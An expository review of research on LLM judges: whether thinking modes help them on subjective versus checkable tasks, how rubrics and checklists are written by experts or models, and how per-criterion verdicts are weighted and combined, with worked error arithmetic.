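# Rubrics and checklists in subjective evaluation by AI judges

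## Why reasoning might help AI judges only on checkable tasks

Large language models now grade much of the text that other language models write. Researchers call these graders LLM judges. A developer gives the judge a question, one or more answers and instructions, and the judge returns a score or a preference. Developers use judges to rank systems on benchmarks and to supply the reward when training new models, because human evaluation is too expensive and slow at this volume.

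Many current models can reason in writing before they answer. Doing so makes AI judges much more accurate on mathematics and code, but often adds little on other material. One explanation is that mathematics and code give the judge something to check. If so, reasoning should also help with subjective judgments when a rubric splits them into small checkable questions.

### Scoring, comparing and three kinds of reasoning

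A judge can score one answer or compare two. When it scores, it gives the answer a number, say from 1 to 5, and researchers usually measure how well these scores correlate with human ratings. When it compares, it picks the better of two answers to the same question. Its accuracy is the share of pairs on which its choice matches the dataset's label, and random guessing gives 50%. A judge may score answer B higher than answer A but still pick A when comparing the two directly. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) attributes such conflicts to a poorly calibrated internal scale, which matters less when the judge can compare two answers.

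The word "reasoning" can refer to three things. A requested rationale is an explanation that the prompt asks the model to write before its verdict, often called chain-of-thought, and almost any model can write one. *J1* (2025) recounts that judges first reasoned this way, and that developers later trained the reasoning itself, eventually through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. A thinking mode is one in which the model, as a result of training, writes out long working before its answer, and users can switch it on or off. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have such a switch, so researchers can compare the same model with and without thinking. An effort setting controls how much of this working the model does. The set-up of *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) shows that the GPT, Claude and Gemini families each have one, under slightly different names. *Grading Needs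 a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) varies this setting for judges that are given a rubric.

Results from one judging setup do not carry over to another. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), judges that assigned scores did better without a requested rationale in 30 of 40 cases. The proposed explanation is that a model initially spreads its probability over several scores, and that this information is lost when the model writes out one line of argument and commits to a single score. Smaller models that had to choose between two answers, however, often did better with a rationale. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models of that period on 20 datasets with human labels and found no systematic improvement from requesting a rationale.

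### The same models with thinking on and off

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters (a rough measure of size) with thinking mode on and off to isolate its effect. The models judged pairs of answers from JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. The reasoning gain is a judge's accuracy with reasoning minus its accuracy without it. Overall accuracy rose from 70.0% to 78.4% for the smallest model, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the middle one and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the largest. With reasoning, the smallest model used about 19 times as many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and the other two used about six times as many.

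The gains behind those averages varied sharply by subject. They were largest in mathematics and coding, where they also took the least extra computation. Turning on thinking helped the judge little on safety and knowledge questions, and on some of them it did worse.

Individual cases suggest why. In one, two answers disagreed about the power of 7 in the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. With thinking off, the judge preferred the answer with the fuller explanation, although that answer had miscounted the contribution of 49. With thinking on, the judge calculated the power itself and got eight, counting one factor from each of the seven multiples of 7 and an extra one from 49. In another case, about why Mars looks red, one answer wrongly named copper oxide and the other correctly named iron oxide; the judge chose correctly in both modes. On a medical question about tuning forks, the judge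 chose correctly with thinking off but reasoned its way to the wrong answer with thinking on. Zhang and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases suggest a mechanism but don't show how often it operates.

The comparison is well controlled, except that the "non-reasoning" judge was also instructed to write a short explanation before its verdict. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the gain from a thinking mode over a brief requested explanation. The gain over no written reasoning at all could be larger or smaller.

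The categories in the three benchmarks also do not separate verifiable tasks from subjective ones. Half of JudgeBench consists of knowledge questions, which are college-level multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics and law. These have right answers, but a judge that does not remember the relevant fact cannot derive it by thinking longer. Safety questions mostly concern whether a model should have refused a request, which depends on a policy that the judge may not have. None of the benchmarks has a separate category for poems or condolence letters. The results show that reasoning helps where the judge can work out the answer from the material it has, but they provide little evidence about whether it helps with matters of taste.

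A similar experiment makes the division look even less clear. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested small Qwen3 models on RewardBench with thinking mode on and off, and showed them each pair of responses in both orders. The table gives the percentage accuracy of two of the models.

| RewardBench category | 1.7B, thinking off | 1.7B, thinking on | 4B, thinking off | 4B, thinking on |
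|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | 65.8 | 86.9 | 77.1 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 46.6 | 60.1 | 60.1 | 78.8 |
| Safety | 71.6 | 71.7 | 84.2 | 87.7 |
| Chat | 86.5 | 93.0 | 95.1 | 96.1 |

Thinking raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's score on Chat Hard by 18.7 points, almost as much as the 19.0 points on mathematics and code. Jayarao and colleagues describe Chat Hard as full of subtle and ambiguous comparisons, which would count against the idea that only checkable tasks benefit. But many of its pairs come from LLMBar, a collection in which one answer follows the instruction and the other departs from it while looking more polished, and a judge can check whether an answer followed the instruction. The ordinary Chat category is less informative because the same judge already scored 95.1% without thinking and had almost no room to improve.

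Thinking did not bring models' ratings closer to people's when they judged the creativity of images, which is a clearly subjective task. In *How LLMs See Creativity*, Orwig and Beaty (2026) asked three models to rate 992 AI-generated images and 1,500 hand-drawn sketches from 1 to 5, once with thinking mode off and once with it on, and correlated the ratings with those of human raters. Across the six comparisons, turning thinking on raised the correlation by at most 0.012, and the largest drop was from 0.637 to 0.562, for Qwen 3.6 Plus on the AI-generated images. Thinking did change the ratings, since a model's scores in the two modes correlated at only 0.51 to 0.76.

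Two other results fit the same pattern, though neither isolates the cause as well. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, screened so that neither text in a pair had an edge in correctness or length. General-purpose judges averaged 53.9%, close to chance, and those with reasoning abilities had no systematic advantage. However, the reasoning and non-reasoning judges were different models, so other differences between them could mask an effect. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), judges with an effort setting assessed AI agents that operate a computer. More effort usually helped, and GPT-5.6-Sol at its maximum came within two points of people at identifying which subgoal an agent was pursuing. But when judging whether a subgoal was feasible, the two larger GPT-5.6 models generally scored lower with more effort, apparently because they came to overestimate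 what was feasible. *OSWorld-Pro* separately describes feasibility as more subjective, because it is not always clear whether a task is impossible or a practical method has just not been found yet.

### The verifiability explanation and its rivals

The verifiability explanation holds that reasoning helps judges by letting them check answers, so it helps only where there is something to check. Written working lets a model produce an intermediate result, compare it with the answer in front of it and catch a mismatch. The number eight was enough to decide the factor-of-7 case, but there is no such number for comparing two condolence letters. More working on the letters produces more considerations, some of them irrelevant, and no way to decide between them.

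The idea came from research on models solving problems. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) pooled more than 100 papers on chain-of-thought, ran further tests on 20 datasets with 14 models, and found large benefits mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, asking for a rationale made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. These findings may not apply to judges, because judging a proof is a different task from writing one. The gains that Zhang and colleagues found in mathematics and coding suggest that they do apply in those subjects. Given the same team's results on knowledge, "checkable" has to mean checkable with what the judge has at hand, which excludes a fact in a textbook that the judge cannot open.

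Two rival explanations fit much of the same evidence. The first is that the pattern comes from how the models were trained, not from the subject matter of the judging task. Developers taught open models to reason mostly by rewarding correct solutions in mathematics and code, so their reasoning may help only in those areas. The second is that reasoning does improve subjective judgments, but the human labels on subjective tasks are too noisy to show it.

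Reasoning may help AI judges only on checkable tasks because they learned to reason on such tasks. Research on problem-solving provides good evidence for this explanation. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 models before and after reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by 2.87% on the kinds of task used in training and fell by 3.19% on other kinds. The researchers then trained three copies of one small model, one each on mathematics, code and knowledge-heavy questions. Gains transferred between mathematics and code but not to law, finance or medicine. However, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) examined more than 20 reasoning models and found that some did carry their mathematical gains into other domains. If training is the cause, judges trained to reason about preferences should do better on subjective tasks. *Beyond Correctness*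 offers tentative support, as one such model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, scored 81.8% on the English creative texts. But two sibling models scored only 56.8% and 62.5%, so the high score may reflect that particular model as much as its training method.

As for noise, people do disagree a good deal about subjective work. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) cites a ceiling of about 70 to 80% on how often human raters agree about preferences, and none of the seven automatic graders it tested passed 70% on everyday subjective requests. A little arithmetic shows how much such disagreement could hide. Suppose a judge picks the answer that most people would prefer with probability p, and the label, which comes from one rater, records that same answer with probability q. If the two kinds of error are independent, measured accuracy is

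pq + (1 − p)(1 − q),

and a real improvement in p shows up multiplied by 2q − 1. Two raters who agree 75% of the time correspond to a q of about 0.85. A real gain of ten points would then appear as about seven. Noise at this level could easily bury a gain of one or two points in a small study, but it could not bury one like the 19 points that Jayarao and colleagues found for mathematics and code. Nor does random noise turn an improvement into a loss, as it would have to do for Qwen 3.6 Plus on the creativity ratings, except by chance.

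Comparisons with individual human raters also suggest that judges can improve before they reach the limit set by the labels. Bavaresco and colleagues estimated how well one person's ratings match the group's pooled ratings, and on most datasets the models fell clearly short of that figure. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) held out one human rater at a time on three software-engineering benchmarks, including one on code readability, and likewise found that the best judges scored below the matched human baseline overall. However, disagreement between raters may reflect more than noise. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that experts who disagree may hold different views of what good work is. If so, a pooled label is a compromise between standards, and better reasoning may not bring a judge any closer to it.

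### What a rubric would change

A rubric is a set of criteria for judging an answer, and each criterion is one statement or question that the judge decides separately. Take a request for a condolence letter to a colleague whose father has died. For a holistic judgment, a single overall verdict, the judge just says which of two letters is better. A rubric might ask instead:

- Does the letter mention the father's death directly?
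- Does it include something specific about the father or the colleague?
- Does it avoid advice on how to grieve?
- Does it offer a definite form of help?
- Is the tone warm without being sentimental?

This rubric is also a checklist, because every answer is yes or no. Rubrics vary in who writes them and in how they combine the separate verdicts into a score. The feature that matters for the verifiability explanation is that a reader could settle the first four questions by pointing to a line in the letter, or to the lack of one, but could not settle the overall verdict that way.

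To test the verifiability explanation, researchers could measure a single judge's accuracy on the same human-labelled answers with and without a rubric, and with reasoning on and off in each case. If the explanation is right, reasoning should improve accuracy more with the rubric than without it. The accuracies below are invented to show what different outcomes would mean.

| No rubric, reasoning off → on | With rubric, reasoning off → on | Most natural reading |
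|---|---|---|
| 62 → 63 | 70 → 78 | The rubric gave the reasoning something to check |
| 62 → 63 | 78 → 78 | The rubric had already done the thinking |
| 62 → 63 | 64 → 64 | The criteria were still subjective, or missed what people cared about |

The outcome in the top row would support the verifiability explanation, since the gain rises from one point to eight once there are criteria to check. It would also count against the noise explanation, because a gain appears even though the labels are the same in all four measurements. It would be weaker evidence against the training explanation, because the rubric could have made letter-writing more like the step-by-step checks on which the model trained. Researchers would have to change both how the judge learned to reason and what it reads to separate the verifiability and training explanations.

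When the gain with a rubric is zero, the result is much harder to interpret. The criteria may be so easy that reasoning has nothing to add, as when a judge without reasoning can already tell whether a letter mentions a death. Or they may still be subjective. "Warm without being sentimental" is a narrower question than "which letter is better", but it is still a matter of judgment, so the verifiability explanation predicts no gain on it either. One rubric can contain both kinds of criteria, and the average gain doesn't show which is which. The level of accuracy can help distinguish them, as the lower rows of the table suggest, but it isn't reliable, because 78% with and without reasoning might also be the highest accuracy the human labels allow. A better check is to collect human labels on each criterion. A criterion would count as too easy if the judge were nearly perfect on it without reasoning,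 and as subjective if people disagreed about it and the judge's accuracy were middling with and without reasoning.

Reasoning should help AI judges with criteria that have definite answers but take some work to check. For example, a rubric for a travel plan could require that the total cost stay under 900 euros, or that every connection leave at least an hour to change trains. A gain on such criteria would be real, but it would only show that reasoning helps with the arithmetic in a travel plan, not that it helps a judge decide which trip sounds more enjoyable.

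A rubric can make a judge reason in writing even when its thinking mode is off. For example, a judge that must record five verdicts before it gives a score writes down five intermediate steps. This complicates the "reasoning off" condition, because some of the apparent benefit of the criteria may come from writing anything structured at all.

### Writing, applying and combining criteria

Reasoning could affect a rubric-based judgment at three steps: writing the criteria, applying each of them to the answer, and combining the separate verdicts into one result. An experiment that finds no gain from reasoning at one step is weak evidence about the other two.

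*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think that applying criteria and combining them are quite different problems. In the study, 21 LLM judges compared 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate attributes such as clarity, specificity and harmfulness. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer had more of a given attribute 85.9% of the time. This figure excludes two judges with a strong position bias, as well as any attribute verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places. Seven human raters showed a similar pattern on 21 cases selected because models had disagreed about them, agreeing on 57.6% of overall verdicts and 92.8% of attribute verdicts. In one example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans. All 19 found the same plan more specific, but they disagreed, largely about how much specificity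 should count.

If most subjective disagreement arises in weighing the criteria, reasoning harder about each one will not remove much of it. Correctness is an important exception that the average obscures. Among judges who chose different winners, agreement was 91.5% on harmfulness but only 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct and 64.2% on factual accuracy. The attributes with the most definite answers were among those on which judges agreed least, presumably because correctness takes work to establish. If reasoning could help judges apply any criteria, it would be these. However, agreement does not prove accuracy, because judges may share a mistake.

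Unlike applying each criterion, combining the verdicts may have no right answer until someone chooses a standard. Cao and colleagues kept every attribute verdict fixed, learned new weights for the attributes from the human or benchmark labels in each dataset, and raised average agreement with held-out labels from 66.48% to 71.97%. The improvement required no further reasoning about the answers. It came from information about what the labellers valued, which a judge cannot deduce from the two answers alone. An experiment that adds up the verdicts with a fixed formula therefore tests only whether reasoning helps the judge apply the criteria. If the judge instead reads the rubric and gives an overall verdict, the experiment tests applying and combining together.

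Writing the criteria is the easiest step of judging to overlook. A judge that reasons without a rubric may spend much of its reasoning deciding what a good condolence letter, for example, should contain. If it is given a rubric, a person or another model has already done that work. The gain from reasoning could then shrink, even though reasoning was useful for working out the criteria.

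## How rubrics and checklists are written, applied and added up

In 2023, developers who wanted more than a verdict from an LLM judge usually gave it one rubric for each type of task. For summaries, the judge scored every text from 1 to 5 on qualities such as coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. In 2024, researchers broke these scales into yes/no questions, and some began to write new questions for each prompt.

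### From shared scales to questions about one prompt

In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) argue that a quality such as fluency covers too many things for one number, and that different judge models therefore score the same text differently. Their method keeps one rubric for the whole task but makes it much more detailed. People first divide each quality into parts, so that fluency in summaries becomes formatting, grammar, completeness and readability. They then write a seed question for each part, such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?", and GPT-4o adds broader and narrower variants. A final filter drops duplicates, questions that belong under another quality, and questions where "yes" would not mean the text is better. Lee and colleagues had people choose the parts because models that did so mixed up qualities such as coherence and fluency.

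A checklist written for all summaries cannot cover what one user asked for. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) has a separate checklist for each of its 500 instructions, with 2,250 questions in all. One expert wrote the questions for an instruction, and a second checked that each covered a single requirement. For example, one instruction requests ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, followed by a two-sentence summary. Its eight questions include whether there are exactly ten reviews and whether each is one sentence long. Even a small deviation, such as one review with two sentences, is enough for a "no".

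Human raters also agreed more with one another when they used the checklist questions. Three specialists in language processing rated answers to 50 of the instructions, first with an overall score from 1 to 5 and then with the checklist. Their agreement on which of two answers was better, measured by kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), rose from 0.284 with overall scores to 0.532 with checklists. Because the overall scores always came first, the raters' growing familiarity with the answers may explain part of the rise. Some of the questions were still matters of opinion. For an instruction to write a questionnaire that helps hotel guests review their stay, one question was whether the questionnaire is helpful, and Qin and colleagues concede that people would struggle to agree on what "helpful" means.

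Expert checklists are slow to write, so later methods have a model write them. *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025) describes TICK, a 2024 method in which a model generates the checklist from the instruction. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) includes a prompt of this kind. The model sees only the instruction and writes two to eight precise questions, which may cover explicit requirements or "generally sensible criteria for the problem domain". The second category lets the model add its own idea of a good answer. *XIFBench* (2025) rules this out by telling GPT-4o to derive every question strictly from the instruction, without inference. It also has GPT-4o split compound requirements, because a judge asked whether a text is formal and brief has no correct answer to give if the text is formal but too long.

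### Rubrics written by physicians

The most important requirements are often ones the user did not know to state. In HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote the criteria, so a rubric can require a warning or a follow-up question that the patient never requested. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*), and negative points mark something a reply should not do. The original judge is GPT-4.1, according to *MeditronFO* (2026). It reads the conversation and the reply and marks each criterion "met" or "not met".

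Besides the criteria written for individual conversations, HealthBench has 34 "consensus criteria" that recur across many conversations, such as whether a reply seeks missing context or refers an emergency to a doctor. OpenAI collected physicians' verdicts on these shared criteria and used them to calculate how well the judge agrees with physicians. The resulting figures therefore do not directly measure how well the judge applies criteria written for a single conversation.

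### Rubrics written by models

In *RocketEval*, Wei, Wen and colleagues (2025) have GPT-4o read each prompt and write a checklist of five to ten questions, which a small, cheap judge then answers. The idea came from an experiment on WildBench, a set of real user requests. Qwen2-7B's scores agreed with Claude-3.5-Sonnet's on 42.8% of comparisons when it gave only a score, 45.3% when it first wrote its own analysis, and 60.3% when it read GPT-4o's analysis instead. The small judge could use a good analysis that it could not write itself, so RocketEval provides one in compact form as a checklist.

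Such a checklist can contain the answer. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, the request is for the date of the 15th day after Christmas 2024, and one checklist question is whether the response includes "Jan 9 2025". GPT-4o has already calculated the date, so the judge only has to look for it in the response. The question works like a small reference answer, although no person supplied or checked it.

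Other methods also show the rubric writer sample answers. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues give a model a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer, and the model writes criteria that distinguish them. Some are "hard rules" taken from the prompt, and others are "principles", or general qualities of a good answer. If the prompt asks for a sentence to be made negative, the hard rule is to do that, and one principle is to keep the sentence's structure. The same model then judges the pair using the rubric, and Liu and colleagues discard rubrics that lead it to choose the rejected answer. They then train a second model to write rubrics from the prompt alone, because in real use nobody knows in advance which answer is better. The rubrics that remain can reproduce the original preferences, but the people who expressed those preferences may have had other reasons for them.

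In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) begin in a similar way but end with a shared rubric. In their method, Auto-Rubric, a model proposes criteria for one pair of answers, tests whether they pick out the preferred answer, and revises them if they do not. The method then pools the criteria from many pairs and keeps those that differ most in meaning. After 70 pairs, the process had settled on about 60 criteria, which Xie and colleagues organised under five general headings. To measure how useful each criterion is, they calculate its coverage (the share of new pairs on which it favours one answer), its precision (how often it then favours the right one) and its contribution (the accuracy lost when they remove it).

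| Method | Who writes the criteria | What the writer sees | What the rubric applies to | What the judge returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckEval | People, then GPT-4o | Definitions of the qualities | A whole task | Yes or no per question |
| InFoBench | Experts | The instruction | One instruction | Yes or no per question |
| TICK | A model | The instruction | One instruction | Yes or no per question |
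| HealthBench | Physicians | The conversation | One conversation, plus shared criteria | Met or not met per criterion |
| RocketEval | GPT-4o | The prompt | One prompt | Probability of "yes" per question |
| OpenRubrics | A trained model | The prompt; sample answers during training only | One prompt | The better of two answers |
| Auto-Rubric | A model | Prompts with a better and a worse answer | All prompts | The better of two answers |

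### A subjective prompt in six criteria

Suppose a user writes, "My friend has just learned that she has type 1 diabetes. Write her a message of at most 120 words." The message is personal writing, and two readers could easily prefer different versions. A rubric for this task, with invented points in the style of HealthBench, might look like this.

| Criterion | Points | What it takes to decide |
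|---|---|---|
| 1. Has at most 120 words | +2 | Mechanical: count them |
| 2. Names a day on which the writer will call or visit | +3 | Mechanical: find the day in the text |
| 3. Everything it says about diabetes is accurate | +4 | Knowledge of the disease |
| 4. Suggests that diet or supplements could replace insulin | −8 | Knowledge, which the criterion mostly supplies |
| 5. The tone is warm | +4 | Taste |
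| 6. Sounds like a friend and not like a leaflet | +3 | Taste |

Criteria 3 and 4 both concern medical facts, but the judge needs to know those facts only for criterion 3. For criterion 4, the writer of the rubric has already decided that the suggestion is dangerous, and the judge only has to recognise it. Putting the knowledge into the criterion makes a rubric easier to apply, but it leaves the judge less to reason about, and the rubric covers only the errors that its writer foresaw.

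Criteria 5 and 6, the two matters of taste, carry 7 of the 16 positive points, so a judge that applied the other four criteria perfectly would still decide nearly half of the available score by taste. Replacing "the tone is warm" with something countable, such as whether the message uses the friend's name, would make the verdicts more reliable, but the rubric would measure warmth less well because a cold message can use her name too.

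*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for rubric judging, allows criteria that are yes/no questions, ordered levels, such as warmth from 1 to 5, or unordered categories, such as "too short", "too long" and "about right". The judge may also answer that it cannot assess a criterion. On a test set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, Gemini-3-Flash matched the reference verdict on factual accuracy, a yes/no criterion, 87% of the time. On four criteria with ordered levels, including naturalness and helpfulness, it matched exactly only 38 to 58% of the time, though it was within one level 85 to 93% of the time. This does not show that yes/no questions are inherently more reliable, because the criteria concerned different qualities and an exact match is harder with more levels.

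### Turning verdicts into a score

The simplest score is the share of criteria that an answer meets. If some criteria matter more, each gets a weight. With w for the weight of a criterion and c for the verdict on it (1 for met, 0 for not met), *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubric research, gives the weighted share as

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ).

Qin and colleagues instead add up the "yes" verdicts across their whole benchmark and divide by the total number of questions, so instructions with longer checklists count for more. If a model meets both of two criteria on one instruction and four of eight on another, the pooled score is 6/10, or 60%, while the average of the two instructions' scores (100% and 50%) is 75%.

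Negative points need a different denominator, because a perfect answer triggers none of them. In Rao and Callison-Burch's version the points for every criterion that applies go on top, including the negative ones, and only the positive weights go underneath:

score = (points earned − penalties) / (sum of all positive points),

with anything below 0 raised to 0. HealthBench's points fit this form.

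The first of two example messages to the friend with diabetes is accurate, short and warm and names a day, but reads like a leaflet. It earns 2 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 13 of 16 points, or 0.81. The second sounds like a friend, is short and warm and names a day, but suggests that cinnamon could replace insulin. It earns 2 + 3 + 4 + 3 = 12 points and loses 8, which leaves 4 of 16, or 0.25. With all six criteria weighted equally and the fourth reworded as "does not suggest", the scores would have been 5/6 and 4/6. The penalty makes this modest difference decisive, but part of the drop is double counting, because the second message also lost its accuracy points for the cinnamon remark.

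The person who writes the rubric can set the weights by hand, or a program can learn them from human ratings. Wei and colleagues use learned weights when ratings are available. For an engineering question with seven criteria, where equal weights would be 0.143 each, their method gave 0.296 to calculating the radial stress correctly and 0.069 to using the right inner radius. Learned weights bring scores closer to people's overall ratings, as Cao and colleagues also found. But a criterion can be good without predicting those ratings, because raters do not always follow their own instructions. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, 2025) reports that checklist items with a low correlation to human scores often matched criteria people had written themselves.

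Many systems use no formula to combine the criteria. The judge reads the rubric and both answers and names a winner, as in OpenRubrics and Auto-Rubric, or it reads one answer and gives it an overall score. In a prompt from *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025), the judge first answers every checklist question with yes or no and then gives a score from 1 to 5, where 4 means that the response meets "most criteria" and 5 that it meets all of them. The judge has to decide where "some" ends and "most" begins, and it may weight the criteria without reporting it. *The Rules of the Game* calls judging without a formula implicit aggregation and notes that it is cheaper but less transparent, because nobody can see how much each criterion counted.

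### One call for each criterion or one for the whole rubric

A developer can send the judge all the criteria at once or one at a time. *HelloBench* (2024), a benchmark of long texts, puts all four to six questions into one call to save money. Lee and colleagues also group their questions, after a pilot in which asking them separately made no noticeable difference. Qin and colleagues ask one question after another in a single conversation, so the judge sees its earlier answers. Wei and colleagues make a separate call for each criterion, as do Rao and Callison-Burch.

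The main argument for separate calls is that they help avoid the halo effect, in which an overall impression or one striking quality influences the other verdicts. When a judge gives all its verdicts in one call, it produces each one from text that includes the earlier ones. A judge that has just found the message to the friend warm, accurate and natural may therefore be more likely to agree that it also names a day.

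Wei and colleagues tested how strongly earlier verdicts influence later ones. They put checklist questions to five models as a conversation and filled in the earlier answers themselves, with all "yes" in one version and all "no" in the other. They counted how often a model's verdict on the current question differed between the two versions. For every model, the verdicts differed more often as the number of earlier questions grew, and smaller models tended to be more easily swayed. This is good evidence that earlier verdicts can influence later ones, but the test overstates the effect in ordinary use because real checklists rarely produce an unbroken run of identical answers. The models were also small or mid-sized ones from 2024, the largest with 72 billion parameters. This test and Lee and colleagues' pilot do not settle whether separate calls are worth their cost with a strong judge.

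Judging each criterion in a separate call does not fully remove the halo effect either. The judge still reads the whole answer each time, so confident, polished prose could lead it to judge all six criteria more favorably, even if it never sees its other verdicts.

Even judges that take one criterion per call vary in how much reasoning they write. Wei and colleagues' judge writes none, because they read the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No" as its first word and use the share that goes to "Yes". Rao and Callison-Burch's judge must add a one- or two-sentence explanation to every verdict.

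### How often a single verdict is right

On the 50 InFoBench instructions that people rated, GPT-4 matched the experts' majority verdict on 89% of the questions. The majority verdict of three crowd workers matched it on 84%. Agreement can be lower even when the criteria are factual. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini-3-Flash grade students' answers to university chemistry questions against 27 yes/no criteria. The model agreed with the human graders on 78.0% of 819 verdicts, and on 80.7% after seeing five graded examples.

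For HealthBench, plain accuracy would be misleading, because physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. A judge that always answered "met" would match 77% of their verdicts without reading anything. OpenAI therefore used macro F1, as did *LiveMedBench* (2026), a later medical benchmark. For each of the two verdicts, F1 is

2 × correct uses / (2 × correct uses + wrong uses + missed uses),

and macro F1 is the average of the two results. The judge that always answers "met" scores about 0.87 on one and 0 on the other, which averages to about 0.44.

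GPT-4.1 reached 0.709 on this measure. *MeditronFO* tested a newer judge, Gemma-4-31B, on the same 29,511 cases and found 0.698, against 0.672 for physicians compared with one another. The judges therefore agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree among themselves. Some developers aim for this level of agreement. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) accepts its automatic judge if the judge's macro F1 is no lower than the lower quartile of the physicians who reviewed the same answers, or if the judge's confidence interval includes the physicians' average. Judges with similar agreement can still give different scores. On the consensus criteria, the *MeditronFO* judge scored the model gpt-oss-120b 6.4 points lower than OpenAI had, so the project compares models only when the same judge has scored them.

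Matching physicians is a modest standard because they disagreed with one another on 22.5% of cases. Nearly all the cases had two raters. If every disagreement were an independent slip by one of them, each physician would be right about 87% of the time, and a perfect judge scored against a physician would seem wrong about 13% of the time. To find the source of the disagreement, Borgohain and Mariathas had three models classify the wording of the criteria. By majority vote, 70.3% were normative, meaning that they concern what a reply ought to do more than a matter of fact or procedure. Physicians disagreed more on more normative criteria, but the features of wording and length that were tested explained only 1.2% of the variation. Which criterion a physician was applying explained only 3.6 to 6.9%.

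Missing information led to more disagreement than medical uncertainty did. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where only the medicine was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was. So physicians can disagree about whether a reply meets a clearly worded criterion because the conversation leaves out a fact. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation, and most of the disagreement came from particular combinations of reply and criterion that no measured feature predicted.

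### How errors add up

Suppose that a judge's verdict on each criterion is right with probability p, whether or not the answer meets the criterion, and that its errors are independent. An answer that truly meets m of n criteria then receives on average

mp + (n − m)(1 − p) = n(1 − p) + m(2p − 1)

If a judge marks each checklist item correctly with probability p, whether the right verdict is "yes" or "no", an answer that truly meets a share s of the items gets an expected share (1 − p) + (2p − 1)s of "yes" verdicts. The first term is the same for every answer, so the expected gap between two answers is their true gap multiplied by 2p − 1. Noisy human labels shrink a real improvement in a judge by the same factor. At p = 0.8, 60% of the gap remains, and at p = 0.5 none does.

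Chance also affects the scores. Each verdict has a variance of p(1 − p), so the gap between two answers has a variance of 2np(1 − p). Suppose one answer truly meets eight of ten criteria and the other meets six. At p = 0.8, the expected gap is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 criteria, with a standard deviation of 1.79. At p = 0.9, it is 1.6, with a standard deviation of 1.34. If the gap follows a normal distribution, the better answer scores higher about 75% of the time at p = 0.8 and 88% at p = 0.9. These figures in effect split ties evenly, but ties are common with ten criteria. The exact probabilities are as follows.

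| Accuracy per verdict | Better answer ahead | Tied | Worse answer ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 66% | 17% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 13% | 6% |

A judge that is right on four verdicts out of five picks the better answer outright only two times in three, even when the difference between the answers is fairly large. If reasoning raised accuracy on each criterion from 0.8 to 0.9, the judge would pick the better answer about 13 percentage points more often, with ties split evenly. These calculations apply only to criteria that have a right verdict. For "the tone is warm", accuracy can only mean the chance of agreeing with a particular reader.

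Real judges wrongly approve and wrongly reject criteria at different rates. If a judge approves a share s of the criteria that an answer meets and wrongly approves a share f of those it misses, the gap between two answers' scores is multiplied by s − f. A lenient judge with s = 0.95 and f = 0.35 preserves 60% of the gap, as the symmetric judge at p = 0.8 does, but gives both answers higher scores.

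Errors are not independent either. A halo effect makes the verdicts on one answer rise and fall together. If each pair of verdicts has correlation r, the variance of the gap is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)r. For ten criteria, a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the variance. By the normal approximation, the better answer's chance of winning then falls from 75% to 69% at p = 0.8 and from 88% to 81% at p = 0.9.

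Correlated errors also limit how much a longer rubric helps. When two answers meet 32 and 24 of 40 criteria, independent errors largely cancel out, and the better answer wins 91% of the time at p = 0.8. With a correlation of 0.1, it wins only 73% of the time, barely more than with ten criteria. The calculation assumes that the halo is equally likely to favour either answer. If the worse answer is more polished, the errors all favour it, and adding criteria of the same kind will not correct them.

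Some correlated errors don't affect a comparison. A judge that reads "names a day" too strictly may lower both messages' scores without changing their order. Mistakes in the rubric itself are more serious. If GPT-4o had miscounted and written "Jan 8 2025" into its checklist, a judge that followed the checklist would reject every correct answer and approve any with the same mistake. More careful reading or a second judge with the same checklist would not help unless one of the judges worked out the date itself and overruled the rubric.

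## Experiments that vary the judge's reasoning under a rubric

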